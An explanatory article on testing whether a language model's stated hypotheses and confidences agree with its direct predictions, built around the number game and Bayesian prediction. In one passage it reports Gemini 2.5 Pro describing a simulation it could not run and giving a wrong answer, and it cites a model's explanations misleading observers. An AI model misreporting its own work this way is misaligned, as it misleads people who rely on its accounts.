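# Comparing a language model's stated hypotheses with its predictions about new items

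## What is being compared, and the number game as an example

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces more text. After giving it a few examples of an unknown rule, such as the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64, people can question it in two ways. They can ask "what is the rule?", and a likely reply is "powers of two", perhaps with "even numbers" as a second guess. They can also ask "would 10 fit?", which the model can answer without mentioning a rule. To compare the two kinds of answer, one works out what the stated rules imply about 10 and other numbers, then checks whether the model gives the same answers when asked about those numbers directly.

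A model's *stated hypotheses* are the rules or explanations it gives in words, often as a ranked list with a confidence for each. Its *implicit predictions* are the probabilities it gives to new items when nobody asks it for a rule. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It counts a prediction as implicit when the model labels a new case without having to state the concept behind the labels.

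Agreement matters because people use a model's account of what it has inferred to predict what it will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models and found that the models' explanations of their own answers generally helped an observer predict their answers to similar questions. But 5 to 15 percent of the explanations led all five observers, which were other language models, to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let four men die rather than steer a car into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to steer into the men.

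### Tokens, prompts and hypotheses

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that a language model's main training task is to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the ones before it. Given any text, the trained model computes a probability for each token that could come next, and the software then picks one. If a prompt ends with "Would 10 fit? Answer yes or no", the model may print "no" while giving "yes" a probability of 0.3, and that 0.3 can serve as its prediction about 10. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, measured GPT-4's judgments this way, using the probability of "yes" as against "no".

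The model's parameters don't change when it reads 16, 8, 2 and 64. Its predictions shift only because the numbers are in the prompt, an ability researchers call in-context learning. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) explain this ability as a kind of inference in which the model infers a latent (unobserved) concept that the examples share and predicts accordingly. Whether real models do this is still unsettled. *Position* (2026) cites tests in which language models' predictions violated conditions that such inference implies, such as that the order of the examples should not matter. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats it as an open question whether a program that learned only to predict the next token uses any such concept to make its predictions.

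Inference of this sort needs a hypothesis space, the set of rules under consideration. For prediction, a rule is just the set of numbers that fit it, so "even numbers" and "multiples of two" are the same hypothesis. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 have 2¹⁰⁰ subsets. Of these, 2⁹⁶ contain 16, 8, 2 and 64, and exactly half of those also contain 10. A learner given these four examples therefore can't predict better than chance whether 10 fits the rule, unless it considers fewer subsets or gives some more weight than others.

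### The number game

Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a game that makes the weighting explicit. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100, according to a simple concept, and rejects the rest. The player sees one or more random numbers that the program accepts and judges which others it would accept. Tenenbaum had eight people rate 30 test numbers on each trial. After seeing only 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, though they rated 8 a little higher than 9, and 17 higher than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. Ellis sees some remaining doubt in these ratings, because people treated 24 as a possible member and 23 as extremely unlikely. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which follow no simple rule, the ratings fell with distance from the examples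 and dropped below one half two or three steps beyond them.

Tenenbaum explains all three patterns with one Bayesian model of 5,083 hypotheses. Each hypothesis h has a prior probability, P(h), which is its weight before any examples are seen. Tenenbaum gave half of the total prior probability to mathematical properties (such as odd, even, square, prime, and multiples and powers of small numbers) and half to intervals such as "16 to 23". The likelihood, P(X|h), is the probability of seeing the examples X if h is the true rule. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the products to sum to 1. The result is the posterior, P(h|X), which is the weight of each hypothesis after the examples are seen.

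The model then averages the hypotheses' predictions about a new number, weighting each prediction by the posterior probability of its hypothesis. The full model fitted people's ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit, while a version that used only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood had an R² of 0.47. This is a reason to ask a language model for several hypotheses with confidences instead of one best guess.

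Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, and Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, have since tested language models on the number game. Both groups compared the language models with the Bayesian model and found that they departed from it. Ku and colleagues argue that this kind of comparison is useful even for a system that only roughly approximates Bayesian inference, because the departures show which behaviour still needs explaining.

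### Two kinds of prediction

A prediction that averages over hypotheses, each weighted by its probability given the examples, is a *posterior predictive*. The number game has two of them, and it is easy to mix them up. The first answers "would y fit?":

P(y fits | X) = Σₕ P(h|X) · 1[y in h]

Here 1[y in h] equals 1 if y belongs to h and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the total weight of the hypotheses that contain y. This is the *membership probability* of y. Ellis uses the same formula with hypotheses that are English sentences, which is close to what a language model produces.

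The second answers "which number will the program produce next?":

P(next is y | X) = Σₕ P(h|X) · 1[y in h] / |h|

The new term |h| is the number of members of h. Dividing by it means assuming that the program draws its next number from the rule's members with equal probability. The result is the *next-item distribution*. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the general form, which averages the likelihood of the next output over the posterior. In the number game, that likelihood is 1/|h| for each member of h.

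Next-item probabilities over all hundred numbers sum to 1, because exactly one number comes next. Many numbers can fit a rule at once, so membership probabilities need not sum to 1; their sum is how many numbers are expected to fit. If the rule is certainly "powers of two", then 32 has a membership probability of 1 and a next-item probability of one sixth. Ordinary wording can leave unclear which probability is meant. Padmanabhan and colleagues use a prompt from earlier work with people, in which a program has produced some numbers and the model must say whether the program "will also produce" another. The yes-or-no answers make this a membership question, but a reader could take the wording alone to be about the program's next output.

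### A benchmark calculation

A simple case with two hypotheses shows how the weights work. The rule is either "powers of two" (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, six members) or "even numbers" (fifty members), and both are equally likely at the start. Both contain all four examples. How the examples change the odds depends on how they were generated.

*Strong sampling* assumes that the program drew the examples at random from the rule's members. Each example then has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers". Four independent draws, with repeats allowed, have probabilities of (1/6)⁴, or about 0.00077, and (1/50)⁴, or 0.00000016. The ratio is (50/6)⁴, or roughly 4,800 to 1 in favour of powers of two. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, works through this calculation and explains that if the rule were "even numbers", it would be a suspicious coincidence for all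 four examples to be powers of two. The general point, which Tenenbaum calls the size principle, is that smaller hypotheses gain on larger ones exponentially with the number of examples. After 16 alone, the odds are only about 8 to 1, and the probability that 10 belongs to the rule is still 0.11. After four examples, that probability is 0.0002.

Under *weak sampling*, the numbers are chosen without regard to the rule and then found to fit it. For example, someone might pick 16, 8, 2 and 64 and then ask the program whether each one fits. Every hypothesis that contains all four numbers has the same likelihood, so the odds stay at 1 to 1 and 10 has a membership probability of 0.5.

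| | Would it fit? (strong sampling) | Is it next? (strong sampling) | Would it fit? (weak sampling) | Is it next? (even weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 0.167 | 1 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.0002 | 0.000004 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 87 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum over 1 to 100 | 6.01 | 1 | 28 | 1 |

The last column keeps the equal weights from weak sampling but assumes that the program now draws a number from the rule. This mixes two assumptions, only to show how much the next-item figures change with the weights.

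The odds depend on the assumptions, but 10 stays close to excluded under each of the following changes. If the prior favoured even numbers by 10 to 1, the odds for powers of two under strong sampling would still be about 480 to 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues count 1 as a power of two, which makes seven members and lowers the original odds to about 2,600 to 1. If the program never repeats a number, the original odds rise to about 15,000 to 1.

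The 0.5 is less robust because it depends entirely on which hypotheses are considered. Murphy adds "all numbers less than 100" as a third hypothesis with equal weight, and under weak sampling the probability is then 2/3 for 88 and 1/3 for 87. Another possible hypothesis, "powers of two except 32", has five members, so strong sampling favours it over "powers of two" by about 2 to 1, and only a prior against such contrived rules offsets this advantage.

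There is also no single right choice between the two sampling assumptions. Navarro, Dry and Lee treat them as the two ends of a range in *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*. In two experiments, they found that most people generalise as if they believed in some mixture of the two, with large differences between individuals. So a language model that gives 10 a probability of 0.2 has not necessarily made a mistake.

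### The consistency condition

So the benchmark cannot determine what a particular model should answer about 10. The check instead compares the model's predictions with its own stated hypotheses. It replaces the posterior in the formulas above with the model's stated confidences, which already reflect whatever prior or sampling assumption the model used. *Projection* turns the stated hypotheses and their confidences into predictions about items, called the *stated predictive*.

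Suppose a model states "powers of two" with a confidence of 0.9 and "even numbers" with 0.1. Projecting these hypotheses gives membership probabilities of 1 for 32, 0.1 for 10 and 0 for 87. If the same set of weighted hypotheses produces both the stated hypotheses and the implicit predictions, the projection should match those predictions. A model that gives 10 a probability of 0.1 when asked directly meets this consistency condition, even though 0.1 is several hundred times the strong-sampling figure. An answer of 0.5 would fail the condition despite matching the weak-sampling figure. If the direct question was actually about the next item, the expected probability for 10 is 0.1/50, or 0.002, and comparing that with 0.1 would show a disagreement caused only by the difference between the two questions.

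*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests a condition of the same form, the law of total probability. Under this law, the direct probability of an event should equal the average of its probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by the probabilities of the explanations. Potash has to ask the model for all of these quantities. In the number game, the probability under each explanation can be computed instead, because whether 10 is an even number is a matter of arithmetic.

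The condition is weaker than requiring correct Bayesian reasoning. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that language models which answer without first reasoning at length do not perform accurate Bayesian inference from evidence in the prompt. Such a model could still pass if it used the same faulty weights on the hypotheses for both answers. There is some reason to expect capable models to come close to passing. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) inferred a single degree of belief from a model's answers to some prompts and found that, for the most capable models, it predicted the answers to other prompts well. However, passing does not prove that the model used a single set of hypotheses for both answers. "Powers of two" and "even numbers" agree about 32 and about every odd number, so a test using only those numbers would give the same result whatever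 weights the model gave the two hypotheses.

A mismatch between a model's stated hypotheses and its predictions can come from the model or from the measurement. The model may produce its rules and its item-by-item answers in different ways. Or it may have left a hypothesis off its list, the experimenter may have misread one, or a small change in the prompt's wording might have moved the answer from 0.5 to 0.2. Potash addresses the last possibility by asking some questions in three wordings, which separates a persistent gap from scatter. The *noise floor* is the disagreement between repeated measurements of the same quantity, for instance with reworded prompts. A gap between stated and implicit predictions is weak evidence of a real difference unless it exceeds the noise floor.

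In order, the steps of the check are:

1. Show the model the examples and ask for its hypotheses, with a confidence for each and some room for "none of these".
2. Choose *held-out items*, meaning items that were not among the examples, on which plausible hypotheses disagree: 10 and 24, say, as well as 32.
3. In separate conversations, show the same examples and read the model's probability for each held-out item without asking for a rule. Decide beforehand whether the question is about membership or about the next item.
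4. Project the stated hypotheses onto the same items with the matching formula.
5. Work out the *unmatched mass*, the share of the stated confidence that went to text which yields no predictions, or to no hypothesis at all.
6. Measure the distance between the stated predictive and the implicit predictions, and compare it with the noise floor.

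## Getting the model to state its hypotheses and confidences

Experimenters commonly get a model's hypotheses about 16, 8, 2 and 64 in four ways. They can ask for one best guess, ask for a ranked list with a confidence for each entry, ask the same question many times and count the answers, or write the list of hypotheses themselves and have the model score it. The resulting numbers can differ because these methods measure different things.

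### Four ways to ask

The simplest approach is to ask the model for a single best guess. The prompt in *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) is typical, asking only for the model's "best guess and the probability that it is correct". In the number game, the model might reply "powers of two, 0.8". This gives its leading hypothesis but not where the other 0.2 goes, so the stated predictive can't be worked out from this reply alone. Giving the 0.2 to "even numbers" would make 10 more likely to fit, while giving it to "powers of two except 32" would make 32 less likely to fit.

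A ranked list adds the model's alternative hypotheses in a few more lines of output, and it also seems to make the confidences better calibrated. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compared three formats: one answer with a confidence, two answers with a confidence each, and all plausible answers with confidences that sum to 1. When GPT-4.1 answered open-ended questions, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 0.28 with one answer, 0.19 with two and 0.10 with the full list. This is only indirect evidence here, since confidences can match the facts without matching the model's other predictions. A drawback of lists is that the model writes each entry after reading the ones above it, and having to list alternatives can change its main answer. On competition mathematics, a small model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 73 to 67 percent accuracy when it had to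 give a full list.

Repeated sampling estimates the model's confidence without asking the model to state it. The experimenter asks "what is the rule?" in, say, 100 separate chats, and if 83 replies are "powers of two", that rule gets a confidence of 0.83. This method takes 100 replies instead of one, and the experimenter must decide which replies mean the same thing. It can also easily miss rare hypotheses. A rule that the model gives 2 percent of the time is absent from 20 samples about two times in three.

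With a supplied list, the experimenter writes down perhaps twenty rules and the model gives each a probability. The experimenter can choose only rules whose members are known, and can have different models score the same list. But the list will lack any rule the experimenter forgot, and it may change what the model thinks of. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that such hints can have a strong effect. Before asking which other numbers would fit, the researchers told models some properties of the examples (that 64 is even, a perfect square and a power of two, for instance). Five models from 2024 or earlier showed no clear preference for the smallest rule that fitted the examples without the hints, but the preference began to appear with them. After 93, 43, 83 and 53, GPT-4o's answers strongly favoured "ends in 3" over "odd" only when it had the hints.

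### Generating a hypothesis and evaluating one

Counting samples measures *generation*, or which rules the model produces. Scoring a supplied list measures *evaluation*, or how much probability the model assigns to a rule it is given. A ranked list involves both, because the model must generate the entries before rating them. A model might never generate "powers of two except 32" and still give it 0.02 when asked. It may also be better at one task than the other. Earlier work that Liu and colleagues review found that models often predict new examples correctly without recovering the rule.

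In Ellis's system, a language model proposes up to 100 rules, software removes the duplicates, and a separate prior and likelihood set each rule's weight. How often the language model proposes a rule doesn't affect the rule's weight. The system needed 50 to 100 proposals to fit people's ratings well.

The wording of a prompt can also determine which of these a confidence describes. *Gacha Decoding* (2026), a study of how to get varied output from models, includes a prompt that asks for several responses and the probability of each "relative to the full distribution" of responses. Taken literally, that probability is how often the model would write "powers of two". The consistency check needs the probability that "powers of two" is the rule, because that is the hypothesis's weight in the posterior predictive.

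### A prompt for a ranked list

The following prompt asks for that probability:

> A computer program uses a rule to accept some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and reject the rest. It accepts 16, 8, 2 and 64.
>
> List up to five rules the program might be using, most likely first. Word each rule so that anyone could tell whether a given number fits it. After each rule, give the probability that the program accepts exactly the numbers that fit the rule.
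>
> End the list with "something else" and the probability that the program's rule is not on your list. All the probabilities must sum to 1. Give only the list.

Suppose a model replies with this invented list:

| Stated hypothesis | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Powers of two | 0.70 |
| Even numbers | 0.20 |
| Numbers that come up in computing | 0.10 |
| Something else | 0.00 |

The third rule is too vague to settle whether 10 fits, despite the instructions. The other choices in the prompt each have a reason.

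**List length.** Wang and colleagues found that asking for more than two guesses barely improved calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy), but they scored only the confidence in the top answer. A longer list is useful here because predictions about 10 and 24 depend on the lower entries. A limit of five is enough if raising it to ten hardly changes the predictions.

Without a "something else" entry, a model whose confidences must sum to 1 has to divide them among the listed hypotheses, even if the list is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed a similar "None of the above" option, the gap between confidence and accuracy on open-ended questions grew from 0.10 to 0.13 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.33 to 0.50 for Qwen3-4B.

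Dropping the requirement that confidences sum to 1 raised GPT-4.1's gap on the same questions from 0.10 to 0.18. Rescaling the confidences afterwards lowered the gap to 0.13, but the rescaled confidences were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling also hides incoherent answers, so it makes sense to keep the original numbers.

**Exclusive hypotheses.** Leaving aside 1, every power of two is even, so a model could reasonably give "powers of two" 0.70 and "even numbers" 0.90 if it took "even numbers" to mean "all the accepted numbers are even", which is true under both rules. The words "exactly the numbers that fit the rule and no others" exclude this reading. Only one exact rule can be right, and the 0.20 in the table is the probability that the program accepts all the even numbers and nothing else. If the model uses the looser reading anyway, its confidences count the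 probability of "powers of two" twice.

Letting a model reason before it answers often improves its probabilities, but it can also change the hypotheses it uses. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that worked examples with explicit reasoning moved the models' yes-or-no answers towards smaller rules, as did the hints about number properties. If the model reasons before writing the list but not before making its predictions, a mismatch may come only from the extra reasoning. The simplest remedy is to use the same reasoning setting for both, or to run the whole comparison once with reasoning and once without.

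**Temperature** controls how randomly the software picks each token. At 0 it always picks the most probable token, and at 1 it samples according to the model's probabilities. Counting samples only makes sense at 1, because at 0 nearly every reply would be the same. For a ranked list, a temperature of 0 gives a repeatable answer but doesn't show how much the confidences vary, so several lists at 1 are more informative. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked models each question five times at a temperature of 1. The estimates varied most when they averaged near 0.5 and least when they averaged near 0 or 1, so a confidence of 0.5 needs more repeats than one of 0.95.

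### How much a list leaves out

In most real tasks, nobody knows how many hypotheses fit the data. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles for which a program can list them all. In one puzzle, the model learns which parts of a system change when someone disturbs a particular part, and it proposes networks of causes to explain this. In another, it proposes arrangements of blocks that match a view from above. In a third, it proposes logical formulas that link parents' traits to their offspring's. The model makes as many proposals as there are valid hypotheses and gets three scores. *Validity* is the share of its proposals that fit the data, *uniqueness* is the share that don't repeat an earlier one, and *recovery* is the share of all valid hypotheses that it finds.

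In a puzzle with 160 valid causal networks, three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) proposed only networks that fitted the data. But they repeated some proposals, so they found only 71, 72 and 58 percent of the valid networks, respectively. In a puzzle with 125 valid block arrangements, they found 75, 65 and 79 percent. On the hardest formula puzzles, GPT-5 found 48 percent and Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, found 11 percent.

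Neither a higher temperature nor three times as many samples reliably improved recovery. Chen and colleagues explain this with a bound. If K hypotheses have a combined probability of α, then N independent samples contain on average at most K + N(1 − α) different hypotheses. For example, if three hypotheses take up 98 percent of the probability, 100 samples contain at most five different hypotheses on average. The models' most probable hypotheses were simple. In one test on formulas, none of seven models found any of the more complex valid answers. When asked for formulas of a specified complexity, four of the seven found some, but overall recovery fell for three models.

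Recovering every possible rule would be a poor target in the number game, because far too many sets contain all four examples for any list to cover. The missing rules matter only to the extent that they would have had substantial weight. Leaving out a rule can change a membership probability by at most that rule's weight, which is negligible at 0.001 but not at 0.2. The probability given to "something else" is therefore important, and a model that tends to produce only simple rules may set it too low.

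### What a verbal confidence is

When a model writes "0.70", it generates the number the same way as any other text. The number need not match the probability the model gave to the words "powers of two" when it wrote them. A *verbal confidence*, which is a confidence stated in words or figures, could be a readout of such token probabilities or a separate assessment of the answer.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, investigated this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Its weights are public, so researchers can read and alter its activations, the numbers it computes at each token and layer. The model was given a trivia question and its own earlier answer, and had to choose a confidence category without reasoning. The team focused on the line break just after the answer and the colon after which the model states its confidence. A model processes text from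 left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later request for a confidence. If the model computed its confidence only when asked, those activations would contain no confidence signal to alter.

Several experiments found such a signal:

- Pushing the activations at the line break in a "high confidence" direction raised the stated confidence, and pushing them the other way lowered it. This worked best in layers 21 to 25. At the colon it worked best later, in layers 30 to 35.
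- Scrambling the answer made the stated confidence collapse. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of it back.
- Copying the line break's activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar confidence had no such directional effect.
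- Cutting the colon off from the question and answer changed the reply about 10 percent of the time, no more than a control did. With a shorter prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed the reply about 21 percent of the time.

The model therefore seems to assess its answer as soon as it has given it, and to retrieve this assessment when someone asks. The assessment is largely separate from token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10 percent of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38 percent. Altering activations where the model produces the first token of its answer did not change its confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), which has the same lead author, reports a similar result. Gemma's activations just before an answer predicted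 both its verbal confidence and a confidence based on token probabilities, but the two predictions were largely independent.

A separate assessment can still be inaccurate. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, gave nearly the maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they were right. Kumaran and colleagues studied confidence in a single short answer, and a list of competing rules may work differently because each number can depend on those above it. Their results still suggest that a stated 0.70 for "powers of two" and a frequency of 0.83 in repeated samples are separate measurements, and that neither has to be wrong.

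### Checking that the confidences are coherent

Before using the confidences, it helps to check whether they could be probabilities. Suppose a model gives "powers of two" 0.6 and "even numbers" 0.5, both as exact rules, so at most one can be right. Someone who trusts these figures should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if the rule is "powers of two", and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it is "even numbers". Together the tickets cost 1.10 and pay out at most 1, so the buyer loses at least 0.10 whatever the rule is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a *Dutch book*, and it is possible only if the stated probabilities break the rules of probability. Confidences of 0.6 and 0.3 would be consistent if "something else" got the remaining 0.1.

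The 0.6 and 0.5 are still inconsistent under the looser reading of "even numbers". If the accepted numbers are all powers of two (again leaving aside 1), they are also all even, so "all even" can't be less probable than "all powers of two".

Zhu and Griffiths tested GPT-4 and three other models with similar rules, such as that P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal 0. The models broke these rules in much the same pattern as people do, although larger models did so less. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal bring this up to date with 30 sets of forecasting questions, ten for each of three requirements:

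- the probabilities of an event and its opposite must sum to 1;
- a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it;
- two wordings of the same event must get the same probability.

When they asked each question in a separate chat, the violation rate was above 50 percent for almost every combination of model and requirement. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave a 35 percent chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by a certain date and an 88 percent chance that it would not. When they asked the questions in a single chat, with the earlier answers visible, violations fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. Some of the violations in separate chats may be noise, because the study counted any difference, however small, as a violation and used a temperature of 0.7, at which a model can give different answers to the same question.

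A model can state coherent confidences and still update them badly on evidence. Filbry and colleagues also tested this, using invented proteins for which they could compute the correct probabilities. In one case, four proteins started out equally likely, and a measurement left only two plausible, with correct probabilities of 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B ranked the two correctly but gave them probabilities of 0.643 and 0.357. With reasoning, it gave exactly the correct probabilities.

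A harder version has no exact formula, so it requires a simulation. With reasoning alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro described running a simulation it could not run, and gave 0.847 to a protein whose correct probability was about 0.26. Once it could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266. By the end of longer runs of the easier version, all five models tested without reasoning gave the true answer a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian agent would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent.

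In the number game, then, a model's list may be coherent mainly because the model wrote all of it in one chat. Its predictions about 10, 24 and 32 come from other chats, where it can't see the list, and that alone makes some disagreement likely. Asking for the list in several separate chats shows how much the confidences vary when nothing else changes.

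## Choosing held-out items and reading the model's predictions

In the invented list above, "powers of two" has a confidence of 0.70 and "even numbers" has 0.20. To check whether the model's predictions fit this list, the experimenter must choose numbers to ask about and turn the model's answers into probabilities. Either step can hide a real disagreement between the list and the predictions, or make them seem to disagree when they don't.

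### Which numbers to ask about

The most useful numbers to ask about are those that fit some of the listed hypotheses but not others. For example, 10 fits "even numbers" but not "powers of two", while 32 fits both. It's safer to ask about several numbers that separate these hypotheses, such as 22, 46 and 58, because the model may treat 10 differently as a round number.

Numbers that fit neither rule, such as 9 and 87, test whether the list is complete. If the model gives 9 a probability of 0.3, it may be using a hypothesis it didn't list, or it may count 9 under the vague third entry, "numbers that come up in computing".

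Numbers beyond the range of the examples can reveal a different kind of omission. The examples run from 2 to 64, and both rules treat 46 and 74 alike. A model that gives 46 a much higher probability than 74 may be giving some weight to a rule like "even numbers up to 64".

Choosing numbers at random can miss all this. Without the four examples, 96 numbers remain: two powers of two (4 and 32), 44 other even numbers and 50 odd ones. Suppose a model lists only "powers of two" but rejects 32. A random sample of ten numbers includes 32 only about one time in ten. Even if the experimenter asks about all 96 numbers, this clear error adds only 0.01 to the average gap. Accuracy can mislead in the same way. If the rule is "powers of two", a model that always answers "no" is right about 94 of the 96.

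Liu and colleagues avoided the last problem by balancing their test cases, so that half fitted the concept and half did not. They scored the model's direct answers and its stated concept on the same cases. But a balanced set such as 4, 32, 9 and 87 still can't separate "powers of two" from "even numbers". Liu and colleagues therefore also compared each stated concept with the true one on every possible input, or on up to 4,096 inputs when there were too many to check. They chose examples that left only one possible concept, which suits a test of whether the model finds it. Examples that leave some doubt are more informative for a consistency check, because otherwise nearly every prediction should be close to 0 or 1.

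The number game uses only the numbers from 1 to 100, so an experimenter can test all of them instead of choosing a sample. Bazigaran and Sohn did this with OpenAI's o1-mini for each of 255 sets of examples. The experimenter can then average the predictions separately for powers of two, other even numbers and odd numbers, so that the fifty odd numbers don't outweigh the result for 32.

### The probability of "yes"

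A membership question can open with the first two sentences of the prompt for the list, which describe the program and give the four examples, and then continue:

> Does the program accept 10? Answer with one word, yes or no.

The software then returns the probability of each token that could begin the reply. Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, point out that a model can split the probability of one answer among several wordings, so the experimenter should add up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and any other variants. The order of the options may matter too. When Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, asked models to choose between two options, they ran each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results. The experimenter can do the same here by asking for "no or yes" half the time.

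Each number needs to be tested in its own chat so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, showed models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other places, either separately or all in one reply. In a single reply, each value depended on those already written. The resulting curves were smoother, but they fit the given points less closely and broke the stated constraints on the curve's shape more often. In the number game, a model that has just accepted 10 might accept 24 partly because that is consistent with its earlier answer.

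Lei and Cooper also found that the separate predictions spread more widely when the prompt included a warning that the points did not determine a single curve. An unrelated warning had little effect. If the prompt for the list mentions that several rules are possible, the membership prompt should too.

### Answers outside the format

Suppose that, for the held-out item 10, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.36, "no" 0.44 and all other tokens a total of 0.20. The 0.20 is *off-format mass*, the total probability of tokens outside the permitted answers. Some of it may come from evasive replies that begin with "Possibly", and some from real answers in the wrong form, such as "10 is even, so yes".

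The usual remedy is to renormalise by dividing by the total probability of the permitted answers, which gives 0.36/0.80, or 0.45. This assumes that the missing 0.20 would have split between "yes" and "no" in the same proportions as the rest.

In *STEER-ME*, a multiple-choice test of economic reasoning, Raman, Lundy and colleagues (2025) warn that renormalising can make a model look overconfident. If "yes" has a probability of 0.018 and "no" has 0.002, renormalising gives "yes" 0.90, although 98 percent of the probability went to other outputs. Their alternative moves the result towards an even split when the probability of other outputs is large. In its simplest form, it gives each answer half of that probability, so "yes" for 10 becomes 0.36 + 0.10, or 0.46.

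The formula in *STEER-ME* is slightly different. For each permitted answer o, it computes

α · p(o) + (1 − α)/k

where p(o) is the answer's probability, k is the number of permitted answers and α is their total probability. For 10, α is 0.80, and the formula gives 0.388 for "yes" and 0.452 for "no". These don't sum to 1, so they need rescaling. Dividing by their total gives 0.46 again. Raman and colleagues rescale with a softmax, a function that exponentiates the values before dividing. Applied directly to these two values, it would give 0.48, and it would turn a certain "yes" into 0.73. Simple division is therefore safer for this purpose.

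The next table applies the two simple methods to invented readings for three numbers. Its last column shows what the probability of "yes" would be if all the off-format mass were counted as "no", and if it were all counted as "yes".

| Number | Yes | No | Other | Renormalised | Spread evenly | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.56 |
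| 87 | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.03 to 0.23 |

The choice of method hardly matters for 10, but it matters a lot for 87. Spreading the mass evenly raises 87 from 0.04 to 0.13. This increase comes only from assuming an even split, but it could be mistaken for evidence of an unlisted hypothesis. The example therefore uses the renormalised membership probabilities, which are 0.97 for 32, 0.45 for 10 and 0.04 for 87.

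When a model puts much of its probability on tokens that are not permitted answers, no formula can recover what it would have answered. The experimenter can sample some complete replies and sort them by hand, or reword the prompt until that probability falls. It also helps to report the size of the problem, as Raman and colleagues do by stating how often each model's most probable token was not a permitted answer.

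### The next number

A question about the next number can keep the same opening and continue:

> The program now picks one of the numbers it accepts, each with the same chance, and prints it. Write only the number it prints.

It would be a mistake to also say that 16, 8, 2 and 64 were picked at random. That information would favour smaller rules, by the size principle, and the prompt for the list didn't include it.

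If the model has a token for every number up to 100, one reading gives the whole distribution. Some models split numbers into digits, and then the probabilities have to be multiplied. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, gives the general rule: the probability of a string is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. An end symbol marks where the string stops. For 32, this gives

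P(32) = P("3") · P("2" given "3") · P(end given "32")

For example, if the values were 0.30, 0.90 and 1, the result would be 0.27. The end term is needed for some numbers, because it separates 4 from 48 and 10 from 100. If the model only gives numbers up to 100, eleven readings are enough: one for the first digit, one for what follows each of the nine possible first digits, and one to tell 10 from 100.

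Access to a model's predictions can be limited. Raman and colleagues could see only the twenty most probable tokens from OpenAI's models, which was enough for a few answer letters but can't cover a hundred numbers.

In the example, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to a power of two, 0.30 to another even number and 0.10 to an odd number. The first group includes the four examples, since the program may print one of them again. Grouping makes the probabilities easier to measure and compare, because 0.30 divided among 44 even numbers is only about 0.007 each. The three probabilities are renormalised, so they leave out replies such as 128. Recording those replies separately is useful, because 128 suggests that the model is applying "powers of two" without the limit of 100.

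### When token probabilities are unavailable

Many companies don't give users token probabilities. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI withdrew them for one of its models two days before a conference accepted their paper. Raman and colleagues had no access to them for three of their models and had to use the single answer each model produced. A single answer is a poor substitute because a model that always outputs its most probable answer will output "no" whether "yes" has a probability of 0.45 or 0.04.

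The alternative is to count the answers over many separate chats at a temperature of 1, as with repeated sampling of rules. The experimenter should also switch off any setting that discards improbable tokens before sampling, because it could turn a probability of 0.04 into 0. Lei and Cooper drew 50 replies per condition this way.

If the true probability is p and there are n independent replies, the standard error of the estimate is

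√(p(1 − p)/n)

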